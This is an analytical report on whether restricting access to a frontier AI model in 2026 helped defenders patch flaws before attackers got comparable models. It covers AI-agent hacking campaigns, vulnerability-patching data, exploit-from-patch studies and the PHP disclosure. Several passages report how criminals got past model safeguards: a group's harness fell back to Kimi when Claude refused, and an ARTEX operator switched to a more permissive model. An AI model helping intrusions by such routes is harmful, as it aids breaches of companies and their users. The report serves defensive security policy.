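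Another lone hacker came to light in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched for exposed copies of Cairn, a free platform for running groups of AI agents, and found about two dozen that people were using for crime. One belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites since 25 September and succeeded at more than 100. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* named the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims.

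The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or $50 per site entered, and thought some of the agents' methods were well beyond what an amateur would attempt. The models seem to have been a mix of DeepSeek and Claude Code, though TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says this was hard to determine.

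The extent of the harm is less clear. Breaking into a company's website does not necessarily give an attacker control of its network, and Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages.

The figure of 400 Latin American financial institutions, also from October, needs even more caution. It comes from Straiker, a security start-up, which said that a group called CyberCartel had used Claude, Grok and Kimi models against them. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that 400 counts targets, not confirmed break-ins, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group stole passwords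 from all of them.

Straiker found a database with 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) notes that Straiker named no banks and that the extent of the damage still needs independent confirmation. According to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, Straiker did not say how many institutions the group entered or how much money it took.

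CyberCartel has been active since at least 2012, and nobody has published its success rate from before it used AI. Its system was built to try Kimi if Claude or another model refused a request, and to run attack code the group had already written if Kimi refused too. A group with such a fallback can continue when one model is unavailable, though less conveniently.

### ARTEX and its choice of models

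In July 2026, a Chinese developer released ARTEX, a free tool meant to help security teams test their own systems. The operator sets a goal, and ARTEX divides it among AI agents that look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. It has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and others. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October but that copies remain in circulation.

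The FBI said in November that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. It linked the tool to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions and to a break-in at a cloud backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reported that a group it connects to the Chinese government also used ARTEX, sometimes going from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*.

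Ten misconfigured ARTEX installations exposed their full databases to the internet, which let Check Point's researchers study the attacks. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes two of these attacks. In one, agents stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, of which three passed every check. Model use cost an estimated $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each certificate that passed. In the other, agents pursued 292 separate goals while trying to steal cryptocurrency. They broke into several systems and reported successful thefts, but the attacker's wallet was empty.

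The ten installations mostly used Chinese models, most often from the DeepSeek Flash family. These are cheap models with modest skills. In Semgrep's August test, DeepSeek V4 Flash found fewer than 7% of the flaws, at about a thirtieth of the cost of GLM-5.3. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and ARTEX could connect to GLM models. If these criminals had badly needed that ability, more of them would probably have paid for it. Ten installations are a small sample, and some may have shared an operator, but the choice of models suggests that price matters more for opportunistic crime than having the best model.

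American models appeared on three of the ten systems. Check Point's researchers saw safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model.

### What a stronger model would have added

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, thinks a complete beginner carried out the South Korean attack, because the attacker had to ask an AI where to sell stolen data. He told Fu (2026), in *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse*, that nobody at that skill level could have managed such an attack five years ago. If he is right, AI helped this attacker a great deal. But Yoon is comparing a beginner who has AI with one who has none, while a decision to restrict Mythos Preview depends on how much more the same attacker could do with that model than with the public ones.

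Nobody has compared models in a real campaign by running the same harness against the same targets and changing only the model, as Cloudflare did when it looked for bugs. The campaigns do provide some clues. Fagerland's hacker failed, or had not yet succeeded, at about 1,100 of the 1,200 websites, and a model that was better at exploits might have got into many of those. It would have made little difference at the 100 that the hacker had already entered for $50 each. The cryptocurrency thief's agents got into systems but misjudged whether they had stolen anything, and a model that was better at exploits wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

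So the first premise of the argument for a head start holds best for well-defended software such as browsers and operating systems, where older models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. It is weak for poorly maintained websites and exposed servers. Their owners were already losing to attackers with ordinary models, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public didn't protect them.

The known cases probably understate what the best attackers can do. Check Point told Defense One (2026) that in most cases the AI's role came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring. Cairn and ARTEX operators who forgot to lock their control panels are therefore over-represented among the known cases. An intelligence agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider watching it and is less likely to leave a control panel unlocked.

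## What defenders did with the time

Even where Mythos Preview would have given attackers something new, restricting it helped only if defenders fixed flaws during the 4.7 months before GLM-5.3. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks into that period, Anthropic reported that its roughly fifty Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

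Anthropic did not report how many of these flaws the partners had fixed, and its June announcement of new members gave no figure either. It withheld details of the flaws because they could put users at risk until most had installed the patches, which is a good reason but doesn't explain the missing total. The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it. More is known about the flaws in open-source software, because Anthropic searched for those itself and published a count for each step.

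### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the table, "serious" means high or critical severity.

| Step, as of 22 May | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | Everything the model judged to be a flaw, at any severity |
| Candidates rated serious | 6,202 | The model's own rating |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Serious candidates that security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, examined |
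| Real | 1,587 | Genuine flaws, including some that reviewers rated below high |
| Real and serious | 1,094 | Genuine flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical |
| Serious flaws reported | about 530 | Flaws sent to maintainers, including 175 that only the model had rated |
| Patched | 75 | Reported serious flaws that maintainers had fixed |

Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme, describes all 1,587 flaws as serious, but reviewers confirmed only 1,094 as serious. The 530 reported flaws are not all among the 1,587, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, including the 175 that the model rated as serious. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

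Reviewers had checked only 28% of the candidates that the model rated as serious. Anthropic expected that if the rest were confirmed at the same rate, the scan would already have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 75 patches would then cover about 2% of them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure deadline, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle such reports were already overloaded. The first reason was a good one in May, but the deadline has since passed for the early reports. The later figures below cover flaws of every severity, so they start from 97 patches instead of 75.

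| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The May and November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard. The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity (2026) of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck. Anthropic had updated its figures on 26 August, two days before the probable release of GLM-5.3's weights, so 421 is a good estimate of how many of these flaws maintainers had patched when the head start ended.

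Maintainers produced a little over three patches a day both before and after that date, while new reports rose from about 7 a day to about 41. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch everything they had received by November, although many of those reports will turn out not to need a patch.

Three fixes a day may be an overestimate. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, and Garrity found only 217 marked as fixed in November, 15 more than in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A delay in updating the ledger may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629, but Anthropic had not responded to the magazine's questions by publication. On either count, repair did not speed up as more reports came in.

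### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Before Anthropic reports a flaw through its normal process, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic hired six security firms to do most of this work. On 8 October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November it had nearly 38,000, but people had reviewed only 6,376.

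Anthropic has increasingly sent unchecked reports straight to maintainers who agree to check them. This shifts the work of checking to maintainers without reducing it, and may add to it. By early October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of these reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it lowered the count to 3,225 in November because many reports duplicated its other findings and it had withdrawn some others. Some maintainers had presumably already spent time on the duplicates.

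Maintainers can't rely on the model's severity ratings to decide what to read first. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Reports also become outdated while they wait, and maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them.

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that haven't been patched yet.

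### The case of curl

Billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers use curl, which a small team maintains. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says he signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview in the spring, then waited weeks without getting it. Eventually someone who had access scanned curl for him and sent the results on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of review, Stenberg's team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

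But curl was an unusually hard test, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months and the easy bugs were gone. The result shows that a project that had made good use of public tools gained little from the restricted one, but not that curl was free of serious flaws. In October the team brought forward a release to fix a flaw it rated high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). If that flaw was already in the code in May, Mythos missed it.

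By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, most of them minor. Stenberg writes that invented AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but a large volume of good ones is harder to handle. The team refused all vulnerability reports during July so its members could rest and return to other work. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will help. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws.

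Anthropic's second scan of curl arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real but of low severity, 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, a result that would once have delighted most maintainers. But the team had to examine all 45 to find five minor vulnerabilities, and Stenberg is considering whether to keep taking part.

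### Companies that fix their own code

Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning a user could fall victim just by visiting a malicious page.

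Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best evidence that early access to Mythos Preview helped. Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of the credit belongs to Mozilla's engineers, who say they also greatly improved how they directed the models and filtered the results. In Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*, Mozilla describes months of "a lot of work and long days". Few volunteer projects could match that effort. Mozilla also controls what goes into each release, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so its fixes reach users quickly.

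Cloudflare has a similar advantage because it runs its own servers and can repair them without waiting for customers. It used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic's update does not give the number of bugs Cloudflare fixed.

Microsoft fixed around 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025. In 2026 it fixed nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October, and it credits AI for the increase, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Nearly 1,100 more in November brought the year's total to over 5,100. So even Microsoft, with its resources, delivered about two thirds of the year's fixes in those three months, when attackers could already download GLM-5.3, a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Microsoft had been a Glasswing partner since April. It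 may have found many of the flaws during the head start and needed the following months to repair them, or it may have found them later with newer models.

Some defenders made fast repairs without a restricted model. Anthropic also reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model. Maintainers of the open-source projects in Anthropic's scan had patched 97 by then. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how severe the 2,100 were, so they may have been easier to fix. Still, the difference suggests that who owns the code affects repair more than which model found the flaw.

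### Getting the fix onto the machine

Administrators have good reasons not to install updates immediately. Microsoft's April security update failed on many machines running Windows Server 2025, and it could make the servers that manage a company network's logins restart endlessly. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued a repair on 19 April. A hospital that installed the original update immediately might have locked out its own staff, so administrators usually try an update on a few machines first. They have more to test when an update contains 1,400 fixes than when it contains 100.

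Finding every copy of the faulty software can also be hard. On 17 November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project fixed a serious flaw in Java within hours after it became public. A great many business applications include Java, and each may carry its own copy. The owner has to replace them all, and according to Hackaday, the scanners companies normally use to find faulty components won't detect this one.

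A large American power company had a similar problem with curl. Its security scanner found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows machine, and its staff asked Stenberg's team to update it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed that copy, and only that application's maker knew how to build a replacement that wouldn't crash it. The curl project had published its fixes, but the power company had to work out which supplier's application had installed the copy and then wait for that supplier to update it.

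Some equipment will never get a fix. In November, SonicWall told customers with its sixth-generation firewalls to replace them immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation and the internet, so an old one is an attractive target. The same bulletin mentions connected devices that run for 20 years, many of them forgotten by their owners. Mythos Preview could find many flaws in such a device without making its owner any safer.

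Industrial equipment often falls into this group, because operators can't readily stop a pumping station or a production line to update it. Many operators use converters to connect older machines to a modern network. In April, researchers disclosed a flaw in a Lantronix converter. Attackers were exploiting it by late June, according to a headline in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026). They didn't need Mythos Preview to discover the flaw, since it had been disclosed about two months earlier.

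### Attempts to speed up repair

On 2 June, 56 days into a 143-day head start, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. By then, many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic had also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort bug reports, in addition to its donations in April. No one has published a figure for how many extra repairs this money produced.

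The US government announced its own scheme, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It is a clearinghouse meant to coordinate vulnerability reports between those who find flaws and those who have to fix them. Aspen Digital welcomed it but found too little detail to judge how it would choose which flaws to fix first or help operators without the staff to install a fix. Gold Eagle started only about six weeks before GLM-5.3's release.

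AI can write patches quickly, but so far this has helped defenders less than one might expect. Athena, a project run by the security company Chainguard, has collected more than 40,000 findings since June and produced over 2,000 patches, but it planned to begin publishing on 28 September with only about fifty. All fifty concerned flaws that maintainers had already fixed in the newest version but that remained in older versions still in wide use. Maintainers generally won't fix those versions and tell users to upgrade instead. Chainguard writes in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that the bottleneck was disclosing fixes responsibly, never producing them. The company has an interest in this view because it sells secure versions of open-source software, but its own numbers support it.

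Stenberg found that a few of the patches that came with Anthropic's November reports were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the report and write the fix. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Customers then have to do the testing, which suits a company with a good test system and an urgent problem, but not one without the time or staff for it.

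Other developers have started releasing fixes more often. Oracle went from quarterly to monthly updates. The OpenSSH project, whose software lets administrators log in to remote machines, stopped saving up fixes for larger releases because other researchers kept independently finding the same flaws. Frequent releases shorten the wait for a fix, but they give administrators more updates to test and install.

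Governments can also demand faster patching. CISA has directed US federal agencies to prioritise fixes by whether a machine is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Hackaday reports that in November CISA gave agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were exploiting. There is no sign yet that such deadlines have made organisations patch faster overall. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 43 days, but it doesn't give the dates, so the increase may predate the directive.

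Choosing which flaws to patch first probably helps defenders more than patching faster. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 up to mid-November, only around 200 appeared in CISA's list of those under attack, so an administrator who starts with these has a manageable job. But a flaw gets onto the list only after attackers have used it, whereas a head start was meant to let defenders fix such flaws before there was a first victim.

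### Whom the months helped

The head start worked best where one organisation could find a flaw, fix it and put the fix on people's machines. Mozilla is the clearest case, and Firefox users benefited without needing access to Mythos Preview. Other large software companies probably gained too. In Mosk's comparison, American firms in Glasswing disclosed far more flaws than before without becoming slower to fix them. Microsoft's record suggests that many of these repairs came after GLM-5.3, though they might have come even later without the head start.

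Open-source projects gained less. The 421 patches at the end of August were few compared with the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's scan had probably found, but some were important. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge security certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers had fixed it by 22 May, three months before GLM-5.3's release. But getting the fix onto each device depends on its manufacturer and owner, and some devices will never get it.

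Hospitals, utilities and factories gained least from the patches, because they install other companies' fixes and can rarely do so quickly. They could still have used the time to disconnect old controllers from the internet or replace obsolete firewalls.

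## When a published fix helps the attacker

A hospital that installs fixes late can be in more danger after a defender finds a flaw in its software. Attackers have to find the flaw themselves until someone publishes a fix. They can then use the fix to locate the flaw while the hospital's computers are still running the old code.

The patch gap often has two parts. In an open-source project such as Firefox, anyone can usually read a fix in the public code before the project releases the version that contains it. For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. Users then have to install the release, which can take a company weeks or months.

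How much a published fix harms owners who are slow to install it depends on when, if ever, attackers would have found the flaw without it. Suppose a vendor publishes a fix in March for a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found in December. A clinic that never updates is exposed for nine extra months. If attackers would have found the flaw in April, the clinic is exposed for only one extra month. If they would never have found it, all of the clinic's exposure is due to the fix.

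A head start worsens this problem because it produces many fixes in a few months. Attackers without a comparable model can read those fixes, but turning one into an exploit takes skill and time. Once they have such a model, they can work quickly through every recent fix that people haven't finished installing.

### From a patch to an exploit

In Anthropic's N-day study of June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how much models shorten this work. They gave six models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, a model got the public code change, the severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no description of how to trigger the flaw. It first had to crash the old engine but not the new one, to show that it had found the right flaw. It then had to build an exploit that could read a secret from a file the engine normally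 can't access.

The researchers also tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the models had to work from the compiled program before and after the update, along with Microsoft's short public notice.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
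|---|---|---|
| Crashed Firefox's engine (18 patches) | 14 | 11 |
| Built a working Firefox exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Crashed Windows (21 patches) | 18 | 15 |
| Took full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, a public model, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at locating the flaws but far worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's fairly quick Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11.

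Microsoft also publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which administrators can use to decide which fixes to install first. It had rated 14 of these 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14, and took full control of the machine through one rated "unlikely". Administrators who patch low-rated flaws last are relying on estimates based on what human experts can do.

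The Firefox test used the engine on its own, so a real attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits help only someone who already has an account on the machine. For more than half of the patches in each test, Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit, though it had only three attempts at each.

Xiao and colleagues write that an attacker now mainly needs a few thousand dollars and access to the model. But in June, Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos Preview, and no public model could build more than two of the Firefox exploits or any of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards off. The restriction was therefore also protecting people who were slow to install fixes, including those from Glasswing.

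### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

That protection didn't last long for Firefox after GLM-5.3's release in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested the model on the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on the release date, including fixes that Mozilla had put in its public code but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

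GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one required the model to get past a complete browser's protections. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six releases. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would struggle to pay for the preparation. A criminal group that could afford it, or got the setup from someone else, would pay only about $1,000 for each later release.

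Mozilla's fixes alone didn't give GLM-5.3 enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, either. It also had to use a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, at least until attackers find a replacement.

GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Google Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the difference between the browsers shows that a public fix helps attackers much more in some programs than in others.

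### How quickly attackers use a fix

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. When the security firm Mandiant examined 25 N-days in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

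An equally systematic count for 2026 would show how much AI has changed this. The best recent evidence is a few serious flaws from October, which Hacktron followed up at the end of the month.

| Software | Fix available | First known attack or attempt | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language for websites | 21 October | 17 October | Some confirmed break-ins |
| Brotli, compression software used by web servers | 21 October | By 26 October | One attempt failed in all 50 laboratory replays; CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
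| GitLab, a service for storing code (earlier flaw) | 12 October | By 20 October | Attempts; no confirmed break-in |
| GitLab (later flaw) | 21 October | None reported | None |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | 17 October | Attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency |

Attackers don't always turn a fix into an exploit immediately. The fix for the Plex flaws was available for more than two months without any known attacks. Then a researcher published an explanation of the flaws on 16 October, and attacks started about a day later. Most of these attackers were probably waiting for someone else to do the analysis, which a capable model could do for them.

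The GitLab case shows that even organisations that try to update can stay exposed. Alpine Linux, which makes a Linux distribution, upgraded its GitLab server before attackers targeted it, but chose the wrong version. A second upgrade also left the flaw open, because part of the fix came only with GitLab's official packages. Alpine found no evidence that the attackers got in, but it couldn't rule this out and rebuilt the server.

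These flaws drew attention because they were serious, so they make attackers look faster than they usually are. As Mosk found for the firms in Glasswing, attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. But they don't need many. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as relayed by Hive Security (2026), attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, more than through any other method. That figure doesn't show how soon after the fix these attacks came.

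### The PHP flaws, from August to the leak

The PHP flaws are the fullest test so far of what happens when defenders find a serious vulnerability first. About 70% of websites use PHP. The foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it or settled on a fix.

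On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began checking PHP at The PHP Foundation's request, as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif researcher Ryan Austin worked out how to exploit a weakness in PHP on 11 August, and that OpenAI's researchers did so the same day. The security firm Wiz later found the weakness independently with AI tools. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the flaws could let someone without an account run code on a server.

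Austin had used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted programme. But in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card says a human decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

The repair took over two months because the maintainers had to make major changes to PHP's core. By mid-October, more people had to be told about the flaws so they could prepare updates. One of them, Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, heard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. In a post quoted by the blog thezvi, he says his company found the same flaw that night using a frontier model, a harness and the instruction to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". The tip had told them which program to search, but they still had to find the flaw.

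The next day, 17 October, someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks. The request came through a commercial service that hides the sender's address. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). The attacker may have heard about them from someone who knew, or found them independently.

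Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's timeline for 20 October. At about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' catalogue numbers began spreading on forums and social media, without technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the people who posted them was a self-employed consultant whose contact had told him there was no embargo. At 19:30, the PHP project announced that a fix was coming and moved its release forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

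Chainguard had received the fix in advance to prepare an update, but it released software containing the fix at 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users had no update to install. Lorenc apologised for the stress he had caused but told POLITICO that attackers were already using the flaw, which others dispute, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Amazon's record of an attempt on a decoy gives his claim some support but is weak evidence of successful attacks.

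Many organisations didn't wait for the fix. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the official announcement and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. By the next day, its chief executive put the number in the millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. But an attempt is only a request to a server, and software can easily send such requests to every address on the internet. Many of the published exploits didn't work reliably on real systems.

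Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. On 26 October, the security firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken full control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, and the owners had left those pages open to the internet. The attackers also used a second flaw, in the Linux kernel. Dream Research saw signs that the attackers had used AI tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

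Another security company, Check Point, reported attacks on its own products from 30 October. Some of the attackers installed backdoors and tools for destroying data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). By the end of October, Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack in its own data. By mid-November, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and Card had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, though he noted that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

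Attackers still had many targets. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week after disclosure, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had the flaws at the end of that week. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported, citing data from the internet-scanning company Censys, that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives much lower estimates of between two million and just over five million exposed hosts. These totals are rough because many servers don't reveal which version of PHP they run, and the version that others report can be misleading.

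### Why a working exploit was hard to reuse

The flaws did far less damage than one might have expected, given how many servers were unpatched and how detailed the public explanation was. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* suggests that this was partly because each server is different. An exploit built for one PHP server usually fails on the next, so someone has to adapt it each time, and the attacker can't see inside the target to find out why it failed.

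To test whether models could do this, Hacktron gave five of them the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the server only over the web and had to retrieve a particular file from it.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
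| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Worked on a local copy only | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Failed at the first stage | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Failed at the first stage | Over 20 h | $4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than GLM-5.3 in this test and cost more, although Ament and colleagues had thought it might be stronger at exploiting fixes. Hacktron describes only one controlled target, so another run or a better harness could change the result. Its researchers report the same pattern in their own work, where open models needed constant help on hard exploits.

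The result is compatible with GLM-5.3's success against Firefox because the tasks were different. Everyone who installs a given version of Firefox gets essentially the same program, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy. GLM-5.3 also got its PHP exploit working on a local copy, but failed on a server it couldn't inspect. Restricting access to frontier models may therefore protect slow updaters for longer when their software varies from one machine to the next.

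This protection doesn't stop skilled people. On 25 October, four days after the fix, a hacker broke into a deliberately vulnerable PHP server set up with a Bitcoin prize. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*, the contest had been running for about 19 hours. Hacktron had also given the challenge to Claude Mythos, which got an exploit working on a nearly identical local server in under two hours. The contest server then became too overloaded for the model to complete the attack.

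Another explanation for the small number of break-ins, according to Hacktron, is that most stolen data is hard to sell and hackers risk prison. If these are the main reasons, better open-weight models would change less than the test suggests.

### What the head start achieved for PHP

Calif discovered the flaws 67 days before the first known attempt to exploit them and 71 days before the fix. If the maintainers had learned about the flaws from that attempt, they would have had to start a roughly ten-week repair with attackers already active. They might have worked faster in an emergency, but the fix would probably have been less careful. Instead, they had a fix ready within a day of the leak.

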